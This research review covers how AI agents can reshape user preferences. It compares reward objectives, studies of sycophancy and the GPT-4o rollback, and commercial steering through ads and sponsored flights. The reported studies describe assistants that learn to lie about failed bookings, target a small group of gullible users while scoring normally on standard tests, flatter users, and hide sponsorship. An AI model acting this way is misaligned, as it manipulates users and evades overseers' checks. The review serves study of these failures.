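If changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem, the developer has to decide whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Why it is attractive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | She is the one living through that moment | Rewards turning her into someone who gives higher scores |
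| Final reward | The user's at the end, applied to every step | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | The agent gains nothing directly by changing what she will want | Can keep her as she was, or change her and leave her miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The user's as she would have become without the agent | Allows for ordinary development | Gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still cause bad influence |
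| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the agent may not alter how she develops | Rules out influence completely | Often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | The agent can't plan to profit from changing her | Allows clickbait, and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of her, such as a fully informed one | Works if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose, and the agent may still make her real self unhappy |
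| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could come about | Leaves no version worse off than if the agent did nothing | Often leaves nothing to do |

**Real-time reward** is roughly what an operator maximises when it trains a recommender system on engagement over a long period, since each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. Maximising it can lead an agent to influence the user in ways she opposes in every state. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the user has two cognitive states, which we can call an ordinary mood and a generous mood. In the ordinary mood, she gives a reward of 5 if the agent leaves her alone and 0 if it influences her. In the generous mood, she gives 25 if it leaves her alone and 20 if it influences her. She would rather be left alone in either mood, but influencing her puts her in the generous mood for the next step. If she starts in the ordinary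 mood, leaving her alone for ten steps earns 50. Influencing her for nine steps and leaving her alone for the last earns 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185.

Someone who thinks welfare means feeling good might accept this result if the scores measured how good each moment felt, but they come from asking people to evaluate what the agent does, or from watching how they react. A person in a generous mood may just give higher scores, and adding the scores together assumes that a point means the same in both moods. Bob's example relies on the same kind of assumption. His old self could object that −100 is too mild a score for years as a conspiracy theorist, and change it to −10,000. His converted self could then raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop making the numbers more extreme.

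**Final reward** makes it even easier to justify changing someone. If the agent shows Bob a single conspiracy theory, his converted self gives it +100. If it does nothing, his old self gives it +10. The agent therefore scores higher by converting him, even when it plans for only one step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. This would help explain sycophancy. Alice's assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, has much the same incentive.

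*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but warns of a risk it calls "preference laundering". A system could gradually shift a user's preferences towards ones commercially or politically valuable to someone else, and then truthfully report that it was serving her preferences.

Under **initial reward**, the agent can't raise its score by changing the standard, but it can reinforce harmful preferences that the user might otherwise have dropped. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. When the chatbot learns his preferences, he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages them, although he would otherwise have come to question them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories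 to stop him from recovering. Learning his preferences again every month may not help, since each time he would ask for more of the same.

One proposal for dealing with this kind of lock-in is for the agent to give less weight to a user's past values while she adapts to a changed world. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) tests this in a simulation where social norms suddenly shift. The agent also works better if it learns her new values faster. But the agent doesn't cause the simulated shift, and an agent that quickly adopted every new preference would also adopt the ones it had caused.

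An agent that maximises initial reward can even turn someone against the preferences it is serving. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. An agent that maximises his initial reward will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he then gives every step a score of −10. The same can happen with a privileged reward if the developer chooses the ambitious version of Derek.

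### Acting only when every version of the user agrees

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is to compare the agent with its absence. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every version of the user that could come about likes its results at least as much as those of doing nothing. Writing *EU*(*π*; *θ*) for the expected total score of policy *π* when the user in cognitive state *θ* scores every step, the condition is:

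*EU*(*π*; *θ*) ≥ *EU*(*π*₀; *θ*) for every *θ* in *Θ*

Doing nothing always meets this condition. To avoid doing nothing when something better is available, the agent must also choose a Pareto-efficient policy, meaning that no other acceptable policy would be better for one version of the user without being worse for another. ParetoUD combines these two requirements.

In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The agent can encourage either career, or leave Taylor stuck. The future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows the agent to encourage either career, but not to do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) criticises ParetoUD on the grounds that inaction always satisfies it. Taylor's case shows that this isn't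 quite right, though the rule would often recommend inaction.

In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only acceptable policy. By his original scores, each conspiracy theory leaves him 110 worse off than being left alone. Over *h* steps, a policy that shows him *n* of them scores 10*h* − 110*n*, which is less than 10*h* unless *n* is zero. His converted self would gain 200 from each one, but under this rule no gain to one version can make up for a loss to another.

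That is a good result for Bob, but the rule also gives his converted self a veto. Suppose the agent could teach Bob to check sources. If his old self liked this but his converted self would rather be left alone, the rule would forbid it, even if nobody had ever shown Bob a conspiracy theory. The converted Bob still counts because the agent could create him. A more persuasive agent could create more versions of its user, each with a veto, so the rule might allow it to do less.

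The rule can also be too permissive. It allows the agent to push Taylor towards either career, and Carroll and colleagues leave the choice between efficient policies open. If a cookery school paid the operator a commission, the agent could always recommend cooking without breaking the rule. The same problem arises in Sunstein's example of Mary, who would be content with whichever health plan she started in.

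### What the examples leave out

The results depend on the scores Carroll and colleagues chose for their examples. If Bob's converted self gave each conspiracy theory +20 instead of +100, converting him would increase the total score only from the thirteenth step. At +10 or less, it would never do so. But they use the examples only to prove that each objective can go wrong, and one plausible case is enough for that. We can't infer from the examples how often real agents face such incentives, or whether training would produce strategies that exploit them.

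The examples also simplify the agent's task by assuming that it knows every version of the user and how each action will change her. Carroll and colleagues point out that the problem persists even with this knowledge, so better data about users would not solve it by itself.

There is plenty of evidence that what people do affects what they want. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences had been weak or uncertain. If the dinner agent puts a grain bowl in the basket every weekday, the user may come to like grain bowls partly because she has been eating them.

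Users may also not notice an agent's influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI advice, participants reconsidered their rankings more often and moved closer to the AI's ranking, but the researchers detected no change in how participants evaluated the AI. The changes were in particular decisions and may not have lasted, but an operator that looked only at satisfaction ratings would have missed them.

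*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who notice their opinions drifting and respond by clicking less. They can limit the drift in the long run, but only if they stop clicking altogether. In the model, this is worthwhile for users who get little from the content anyway.

"Doing nothing" is also harder to define for a feed, which has to show something, than for Bob's agent, which can stay quiet. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

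The choice of baseline can change what an agent is allowed to do, so an operator could choose one that permits what it wants. Suppose one version of the dinner user prefers grain bowls and another prefers burgers, but both would rather eat either than go hungry. If no dinner arrives when the agent does nothing, the agent may order either meal. If she would order a burger herself, the version who prefers burgers can veto the bowl.

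Kanwal and Tran would let the baseline vary. For an educational agent, they suggest comparing the results with a human tutor's. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate if the person's existing preferences reflect something harmful, such as addiction or discrimination. Under that baseline, helping an addict would count as influence, while leaving him alone would count as neutral.

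### Philosophers on choosing for changing selves

Philosophers have discussed similar problems for people who choose for themselves. Carroll and colleagues trace the modern debate to Parfit, who considered whether someone could evaluate her life as a whole without favouring any particular time. He concluded that in practice she can't, because she always evaluates it at some particular time. Under the "present-aim theory" he discussed, it is rational for her to act on her present aims without giving special weight to future ones. Acting this way is close to maximising initial reward.

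L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard both worked on decisions that change the person who makes them. Carroll and colleagues read them as holding that such decisions have no rational basis in the usual sense, because the standard for judging the decision changes along with the person. Krister Bykvist proposed asking how each person we might become would evaluate the life they would then have. This works less well if somebody else has manipulated the future person into approving.

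Richard Pettigrew thinks that a rational choice is still possible. He proposes taking a weighted average of what a person's different selves want. To apply this to Bob, we assume that his scores are comparable and let *w* be the weight of his converted self. Showing him a conspiracy theory is then worth 100*w* − 100(1 − *w*) per step, and doing nothing is worth −100*w* + 10(1 − *w*). The first is greater, and the agent should therefore convert Bob, if *w* is above 110/310, or about 0.35.

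Most people would want to give that self much less weight. But Pettigrew's method needs the weights as an input, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a good way to set them for a long series of decisions. If a person reconsiders them at every step, she may keep abandoning her plans. Paul wasn't convinced by Pettigrew's proposal either.

Paul and Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made her better off. Pettigrew replied that a manipulative nudge could produce the judgement that seems to justify it, and proposed that she should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues' rule extends this test to long series of nudges, and to versions of the person who may never exist. Pettigrew's test is easier to meet, since the dinner user would only have to approve of the agent's plan now and still approve of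 it later. But it would also rule out some nudges that people are glad of only in retrospect.

### Telling teaching from manipulation

Carroll and colleagues' example of Diana shows why we can't decide which influence is acceptable from scores alone. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. If the trainer nudges her, she becomes energetic and then gives +100 to nudges and −100 to being left alone.

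Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so any objective that uses only the scores and how actions change them must treat the two cases alike. An agent that maximises real-time reward over three or more steps will nudge Diana and also convert Bob, while one that follows ParetoUD will leave both alone. Many people would want the agent to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, although others would say that Diana is entitled to stay on the sofa when she is tired.

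To tell these cases apart, the agent needs to know how the change happens. Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference that could help. A meta-preference is about which preferences to have, as when someone wishes she didn't want to smoke. A "preference-change preference" is about how her preferences form. For example, she may be happy to learn to like jazz from a friend but object if an advertiser gives her the same taste without her knowledge. Franklin and colleagues cite an argument that subliminal methods are wrong because they leave a person unable to understand why she wants what she wants, whereas learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable.

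If Diana signed up for the trainer because she wants to be someone who exercises, her meta-preference supports the nudge, but nothing similar supports converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can't represent meta-preferences directly, because each reward function scores the agent's actions and their results, not the change from one reward function to another. Meta-preferences don't settle every case, because they can change too, and Franklin and colleagues say that a weak one shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

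An agent that avoided all influence would also do harm. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Charlie's chatbot prevents a legitimate change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers how an agent should respond when people's moral judgements change between occasions. The agent should give a person's later answers more weight if they changed because she thought harder, but treat the variation as noise if they merely fluctuated. The same two answers could come from either process, so the agent has to find out why they differ.

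Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how an agent may change someone, instead of a single objective. Three of their five limits bear directly on Bob and Diana:

- **Bounded influence.** The agent may move the user's preferences only so far from the baseline at each step, and only so far in total.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, she must not seriously regret how things went.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The agent must not be expected to make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.

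The other two discourage conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments, and call for keeping her options open when the agent is unsure what she wants.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob has no regrets once he is converted. Bounded influence would slow his conversion, but it would slow a good teacher just as much. Epistemic integrity distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, while a workout doesn't mislead Diana. It would also stop Alice's assistant from telling her that fast food won't affect her health. Kanwal and Tran leave open how large each limit should be, how to measure a change in someone's preferences, and what baseline to use.

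A limit on false beliefs also doesn't help when the agent says only true things. The dinner agent could truthfully tell its user every evening that the burger will arrive first and that other customers love it. After a few months she might stop caring about the January resolution. She would have no false beliefs about burgers, and if the agent asked, she might say she was happy with how things had turned out.

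## Training an assistant on users' approval

An operator could ask users what they think of an agent and use their answers to train it. This seems fairer than counting how long they use the agent, because it lets them judge. Human judgements have long been central to training chat assistants, but people usually judge single answers soon after reading them.

### How ratings become a goal

Training a chat assistant on ratings works much like fitting a reward function to the user's dinner ratings. The scores, *r*, come from a second model, the preference model, which the developer trains to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In the standard version, the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the scores:

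*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

The assistant then writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that it gives high-scoring answers more often.

Suppose the dinner user asks whether a third burger this week is a problem. One answer reassures her and another reminds her of January. If 60% (an invented figure) of raters prefer the reassuring answer, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An assistant that always gave the higher-scoring answer would reassure her every time, although 40% of raters preferred the reminder. Developers usually limit how far training can change the assistant, which reduces this effect. The formula is another form of the Boltzmann model, so a common mistake again counts as a preference.

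Operators can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give in their products. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this is attractive because the ratings cost nothing to collect, satisfied users are good for business, and the assistant can adapt to each person's tastes.

Approval is normally one goal among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists other qualities the company rewards in training, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The weight given to each affects how the assistant behaves. Companies now also train on text generated from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

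Williams and colleagues give several reasons why approval can be a poor guide to what helps people. People like answers that agree with them, which encourages sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user. They rate advice before they know how it turned out. They often can't see what the assistant did, so a user may approve of "Your table is booked" when no table has been booked. A few people may also rate dishonestly to encourage bad behaviour. Carroll and colleagues' point about final reward also applies, because the answer may have changed the person rating it.

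### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens if a developer trains an assistant on ratings like these. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, and had other language models play the users. After each round, they trained the assistant on the conversations that the simulated users had rated especially high or low.

| Conversation | What won approval | What the assistant learned to do |
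|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | Say the booking went through, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking it | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

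The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, some of it was nudging. The assistant might ask, for example, whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The details often hinted that the person was gullible, but the assistant behaved the same way without that hint. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the assistant usually knows nothing about them.

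Two remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant talked people out of booking instead. The harmful assistants often scored normally on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores of the one that targeted 2% of users did not change.

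The experiment can't show how common such users are, because Williams and colleagues decided what the simulated users would reward. They acknowledge that the setup for risky advice was unrealistic. But the result for the 2% depends only on a small minority of real people rating answers this way, which is plausible.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

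The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the ratings.

OpenAI had tried the update before the launch on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. The trial tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward. An assistant that had learned to please people would probably do well in it. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even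 if user trials look good.

### How people rated disempowering conversations

In a study led from Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate or leads them to judge or act against their own values. Because they couldn't observe people's values directly, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using Claude to classify the conversations.

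Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by validating what they already thought. In the action cases, it often wrote complete messages for people to send to partners or relatives. Users usually asked for this kind of help and accepted it with little resistance.

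Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when people seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, partly because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of these cases. Ratings stayed above average when people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Asking for ratings later would therefore still miss some problems, because someone who still believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to complain about the assistant that confirmed it.

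People choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Some of these conversations also may not have been bad for them. Someone who asks "Am I wrong?" may want an opinion, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a robust wish to defer.

Although users rate these conversations highly, training doesn't necessarily make them more common. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then scored the answers with a preference model trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the highest-scoring answers didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. Training with such a model may therefore not cause these replies, but it can't be relied on to reduce them.

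### Advice about conflicts and personal problems

Experiments can test whether sycophancy itself changes what people think. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models' responses with people's. On average, the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often. They also sided with the user in 51% of disputes in which a Reddit forum's community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

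Three experiments then randomly assigned 2,405 people to advice from a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of those disputes and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | +62% | −28% |
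| Imagined dispute, with advice labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

The figures compare sycophantic with non-sycophantic advice. Neither the tone nor the label made a significant difference. Participants trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same title, reported that participants rated the quality of its answers 9% higher. A developer training on these ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

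The effects were smaller in the live chats, which are closer to real use. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, and some participants may have been right about their own conflicts.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an assistant discussed personal topics with it every other day. People with a sycophantic assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others. They also felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic chat about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, which suggests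 that the drop in satisfaction did not come from the assistant turning people against their friends.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chat

None of these results shows that people would have been better off without the assistant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with about 1,500 US adults and 30 decision tasks taken from earlier research. The tasks, most of which had real money at stake, included investing money, sharing it with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and saying how much they would pay for coffee.

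Each participant did ten tasks. In each, they first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger little or a substantial amount. In some tasks, they then made their final decision immediately. In others, they chatted for up to four minutes before deciding, either with an assistant designed to resemble ChatGPT or with a version told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The opening message usually told the assistant which way they leaned.

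The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and about 62% of the arguments it raised were on the participant's side. In all 30 tasks, it also flattered and agreed with participants more than it criticised or disagreed with them.

Conlon and Schwardmann then measured the gap between the decisions of people who had leaned up (towards the higher option) and people who had leaned down. Without a chat, the gap averaged 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary assistant lowered the decisions of those leaning up by 0.113 and raised the decisions of those leaning down by 0.103, so the gap changed by

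−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. Coffee was the only task where there was marginally significant evidence that it widened.

In the more sycophantic version, the 29-point difference rose to 59 points, and 77% of the arguments supported the participant. People's decisions no longer moved closer together. The gap between them changed by −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The extra sycophancy therefore cancelled the ordinary assistant's effect but didn't push people further towards their leanings than if they hadn't chatted at all.

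Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% had expected a different result, predicting that a sycophantic assistant would push people apart. They had just answered a survey question about whether the assistant would be sycophantic, which may have influenced their predictions.

### Why flattery didn't push people apart

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people got useful information from the assistant and allowed for its bias. As a made-up example of how this could work, suppose a burger suits the user on 60% of evenings. When she suggests one, the assistant praises the idea 90% of the time if a burger suits her that evening and 60% of the time if it doesn't.

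Suppose a user is considering a burger, which suits her on 60% of evenings. Her assistant praises the idea on 90% of the evenings when a burger suits her and 60% of the evenings when it doesn't. If she knows these rates, praise raises her estimate that the burger suits her tonight from 60% to 69%, and silence lowers it to 27%. The assistant praises the idea on 78% of evenings, so her estimate still averages 60%. The flattery hasn't made her overconfident, and she can tell good evenings from bad ones slightly better than she could without it. But if she wrongly thinks the assistant praises only 10% of bad ideas, praise raises her estimate to 93% and silence lowers it to 14%. Her estimate then averages about 76%, and she will order too many burgers.

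On this account, flattery does little harm unless the amount is unfamiliar. Some of the results fit this account. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than people who used it less, perhaps because they knew what to expect. Decisions also converged more in chats where the assistant stated more facts. These are correlations, so other differences between the people or the chats could explain them.

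The assistant could also have been less sycophantic than most. To check this, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. All gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment. Sycophancy had not risen since 2024.

### Reconciling the results

The studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

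| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Decisions, mostly with money at stake | 30 economic and social tasks |
| Cheng and colleagues | A non-sycophantic assistant | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | Conflicts with other people |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral assistant | Satisfaction with social life, sources of advice | Personal topics over three weeks |

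Whether a sycophantic assistant looks harmful depends on what it is compared with. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the more sycophantic of their two assistants left opposite-leaning people about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the other did. That comparison alone would have made the extra sycophancy look harmful, but these people were no further apart than a group who decided without any chat. Cheng and colleagues' results show that a sycophantic assistant is worse for repairing a relationship than one that pushes back, but it could still be no worse than brooding alone.

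The subject of the conversation probably matters too. An assistant that has the rules of an investment task can supply facts the user has missed. When a user describes a quarrel, the assistant usually gets only her side, so it has less to correct her with. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are involved, such as in politics and conflicts between groups.

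The studies also seem to conflict on whether people like sycophancy. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and one that challenged them, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of 5) and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But the ordinary version was already sycophantic, so people may like some flattery without wanting more and more of it. If so, training on approval would tend to produce the amount of flattery people like, which could still be more than is good for them.

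### Why closer choices aren't always better

Conlon and Schwardmann's main result is about how far apart people's choices are, which isn't a measure of welfare. Suppose one user prefers burgers, another prefers grain bowls, and each is inclined to order her favourite. If an assistant persuades both of them to order noodles, their choices converge completely, but both have a worse dinner. Advice that helped two undecided people discover their different tastes would push their choices apart.

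In tasks with a right answer, the ordinary assistant reduced participants' errors by about 0.12 standard deviations, which is good evidence that the advice helped. But most of the tasks had no right answer. Two people who would share different amounts with a stranger may both be acting on their own values, and a smaller gap between them doesn't show that either chose better. Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but so did Cheng and colleagues' participants after sycophantic advice.

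An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Participants had about 5,000 chats with the ordinary assistant. If severe distortion of beliefs were as common in those chats as in Anthropic's data, it would have affected about four of them, far too few to change the result.

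## When the agent's operator earns more from one choice

The noodle bar's commission gives the dinner agent's operator a conflict of interest, because the operator gains from a choice that may be worse for the user. The operator therefore has a reason to steer users even when it knows exactly what they want. This differs from training an agent on engagement or approval, which can harm users by accident because these are poor measures of what users want.

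### How a commission reaches the user

An agent can favour the noodle bar without ranking it first in return for money. The commission could affect the user's dinner by any of these routes:

| Route | What happens in the dinner example |
|---|---|
| Training objective | The operator rewards the agent for revenue per order, and it learns to favour noodles |
| Standing instruction | The operator tells the agent to prefer partner restaurants |
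| Choice of candidates | The operator's software drops the café before the agent sees the list |
| Wording | The agent calls the noodles "rich and fragrant" and the grain bowl "a bowl of grains" |
| Omission | The agent doesn't mention that the noodles cost $6 more, or that the noodle bar pays |
| Questions | The agent asks about the noodle bar's strong points and not about the café's |

An outsider could detect some of these more easily than others. A standing instruction is part of the system prompt, the text an operator gives a language model before the conversation starts, so an auditor with access to the prompt can read it. Training leaves no such text to read, and the operator may not even have decided to favour noodles. If it tries two versions of the agent and keeps whichever earns more per user, it will tend to keep the one that sells more noodles. And if the operator's software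 has already removed the café from the agent's options, even an honest agent can't recommend it.

The questions an agent asks are the least obvious way for it to steer a user towards the choice that earns its operator more. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, illustrates this with invented products and simulated users. In one case, the sponsored headphones B are more comfortable than headphones A, A is better on another feature, and the two have equal battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A user who cares most about the other feature truthfully answers "comfort", and a recommender given no information about sponsorship picks B. Across 40 cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% after questions designed to leave out the rival's main strength.

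Another model reviewed 20 of the conversations with slanted questions and judged every recommendation consistent with what the user had said. Checking whether advice follows from the user's answers would therefore miss this kind of steering. Li made up the users and told the assistant to slant its questions, so the test can't show whether any company steers users this way.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

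OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, and set out its principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. The test began in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. In May, OpenAI introduced payment per click and a tool for businesses to buy ads themselves (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By 31 August, ads were available in more than 40 countries and generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). WPP Media projects that advertising in generative AI will reach $100 billion worldwide by 2030 (cited in Axios, 2026).

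OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* lists the current rules. Ads appear only on the Free and Go plans, with a label and below ChatGPT's answer. The company is also testing ads that show while ChatGPT generates an image, a format it announced in October in *Building advertising for the way people use AI*. OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, or near conversations about health, mental health or politics. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

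In ChatGPT, one system writes the answer and another picks the ad. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the ad system uses its own language model to infer from several turns of conversation what the user wants. If the user has left personalisation on, it may also use past chats and what ChatGPT remembers about her. It then runs an auction, which OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describes as relevance-weighted and second-price.

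In the standard version of such an auction, each advertiser's score is its bid multiplied by a relevance rating. Suppose the noodle bar bids $5 per click and has a relevance of 0.4, while the café bids $4 and has a relevance of 0.6. The café wins, 2.4 to 2.0. It pays only the bid it needed to match the noodle bar's score, which is 2.0/0.6, or about $3.33 per click. A large enough bid can still beat a more relevant ad, and the noodle bar would have won by bidding more than $6. When ads launched, OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) to show the most relevant advertiser first. Its help page now says that the order depends on factors including relevance and bids.

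OpenAI says ads never influence ChatGPT's answers, and that by default the chat model can't see which ad the user sees. If so, an advertiser can't affect how ChatGPT words its advice, what it leaves out or what it asks. It is harder for outsiders to rule out that ad revenue influences what OpenAI trains the model to do. OpenAI earns more from a free user whose conversations suit advertisers, so it would profit from a version of ChatGPT that turned more conversations towards shopping. The company says it doesn't optimise for time spent and puts trust ahead of revenue. It also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, which could make it harder to keep ads separate from answers.

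In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. This suggests that people tolerate the ads, but a measure of trust can't detect steering that users don't notice.

### Twenty-three models and a sponsored flight

Other operators may bring their commercial interest into the agent's conversation with the user. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 language models behave in this situation, with each playing the assistant on a flight-booking website. The system prompt suggested, but didn't require, that the model favour airlines that pay the site a commission. Wu and colleagues picked these airlines at random for each trial and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and user type.

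The tests covered seven kinds of conflict. The first five involved flights, the sixth a maths problem, and the seventh a request for help with money troubles.

| Situation | What would favour the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| A sponsored flight costs nearly twice as much as a similar one | Recommending it | 18 of 23 did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to book a flight that isn't sponsored | Bringing up a sponsored one | All did so at least sometimes, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did |
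| The model describes both flights | Lying or overselling | None stated false facts, but Grok 4.1 Fast oversold the sponsored flight about 95% of the time |
| The model brings up a sponsored flight | Not saying that it is sponsored | 65% on average |
| The sponsored flight costs more | Hiding the price | 21% on average, mostly in weaker models |
| The model can solve the problem itself | Sending the user to a paid service | All solved it, but some also promoted the service (Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, GPT-5.1 0%) |
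| The sponsor's service is likely to harm the user | Recommending it | At least 60% in every model tested except one |

In the first situation, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive flight 83% of the time, Qwen 3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference.

The models also treated users differently depending on how rich they seemed. On average, they recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64% of users whose details suggested a privileged background and 49% of those whose details suggested a disadvantaged one. Letting the models reason for longer widened the gap, mainly because they recommended it to privileged users more often.

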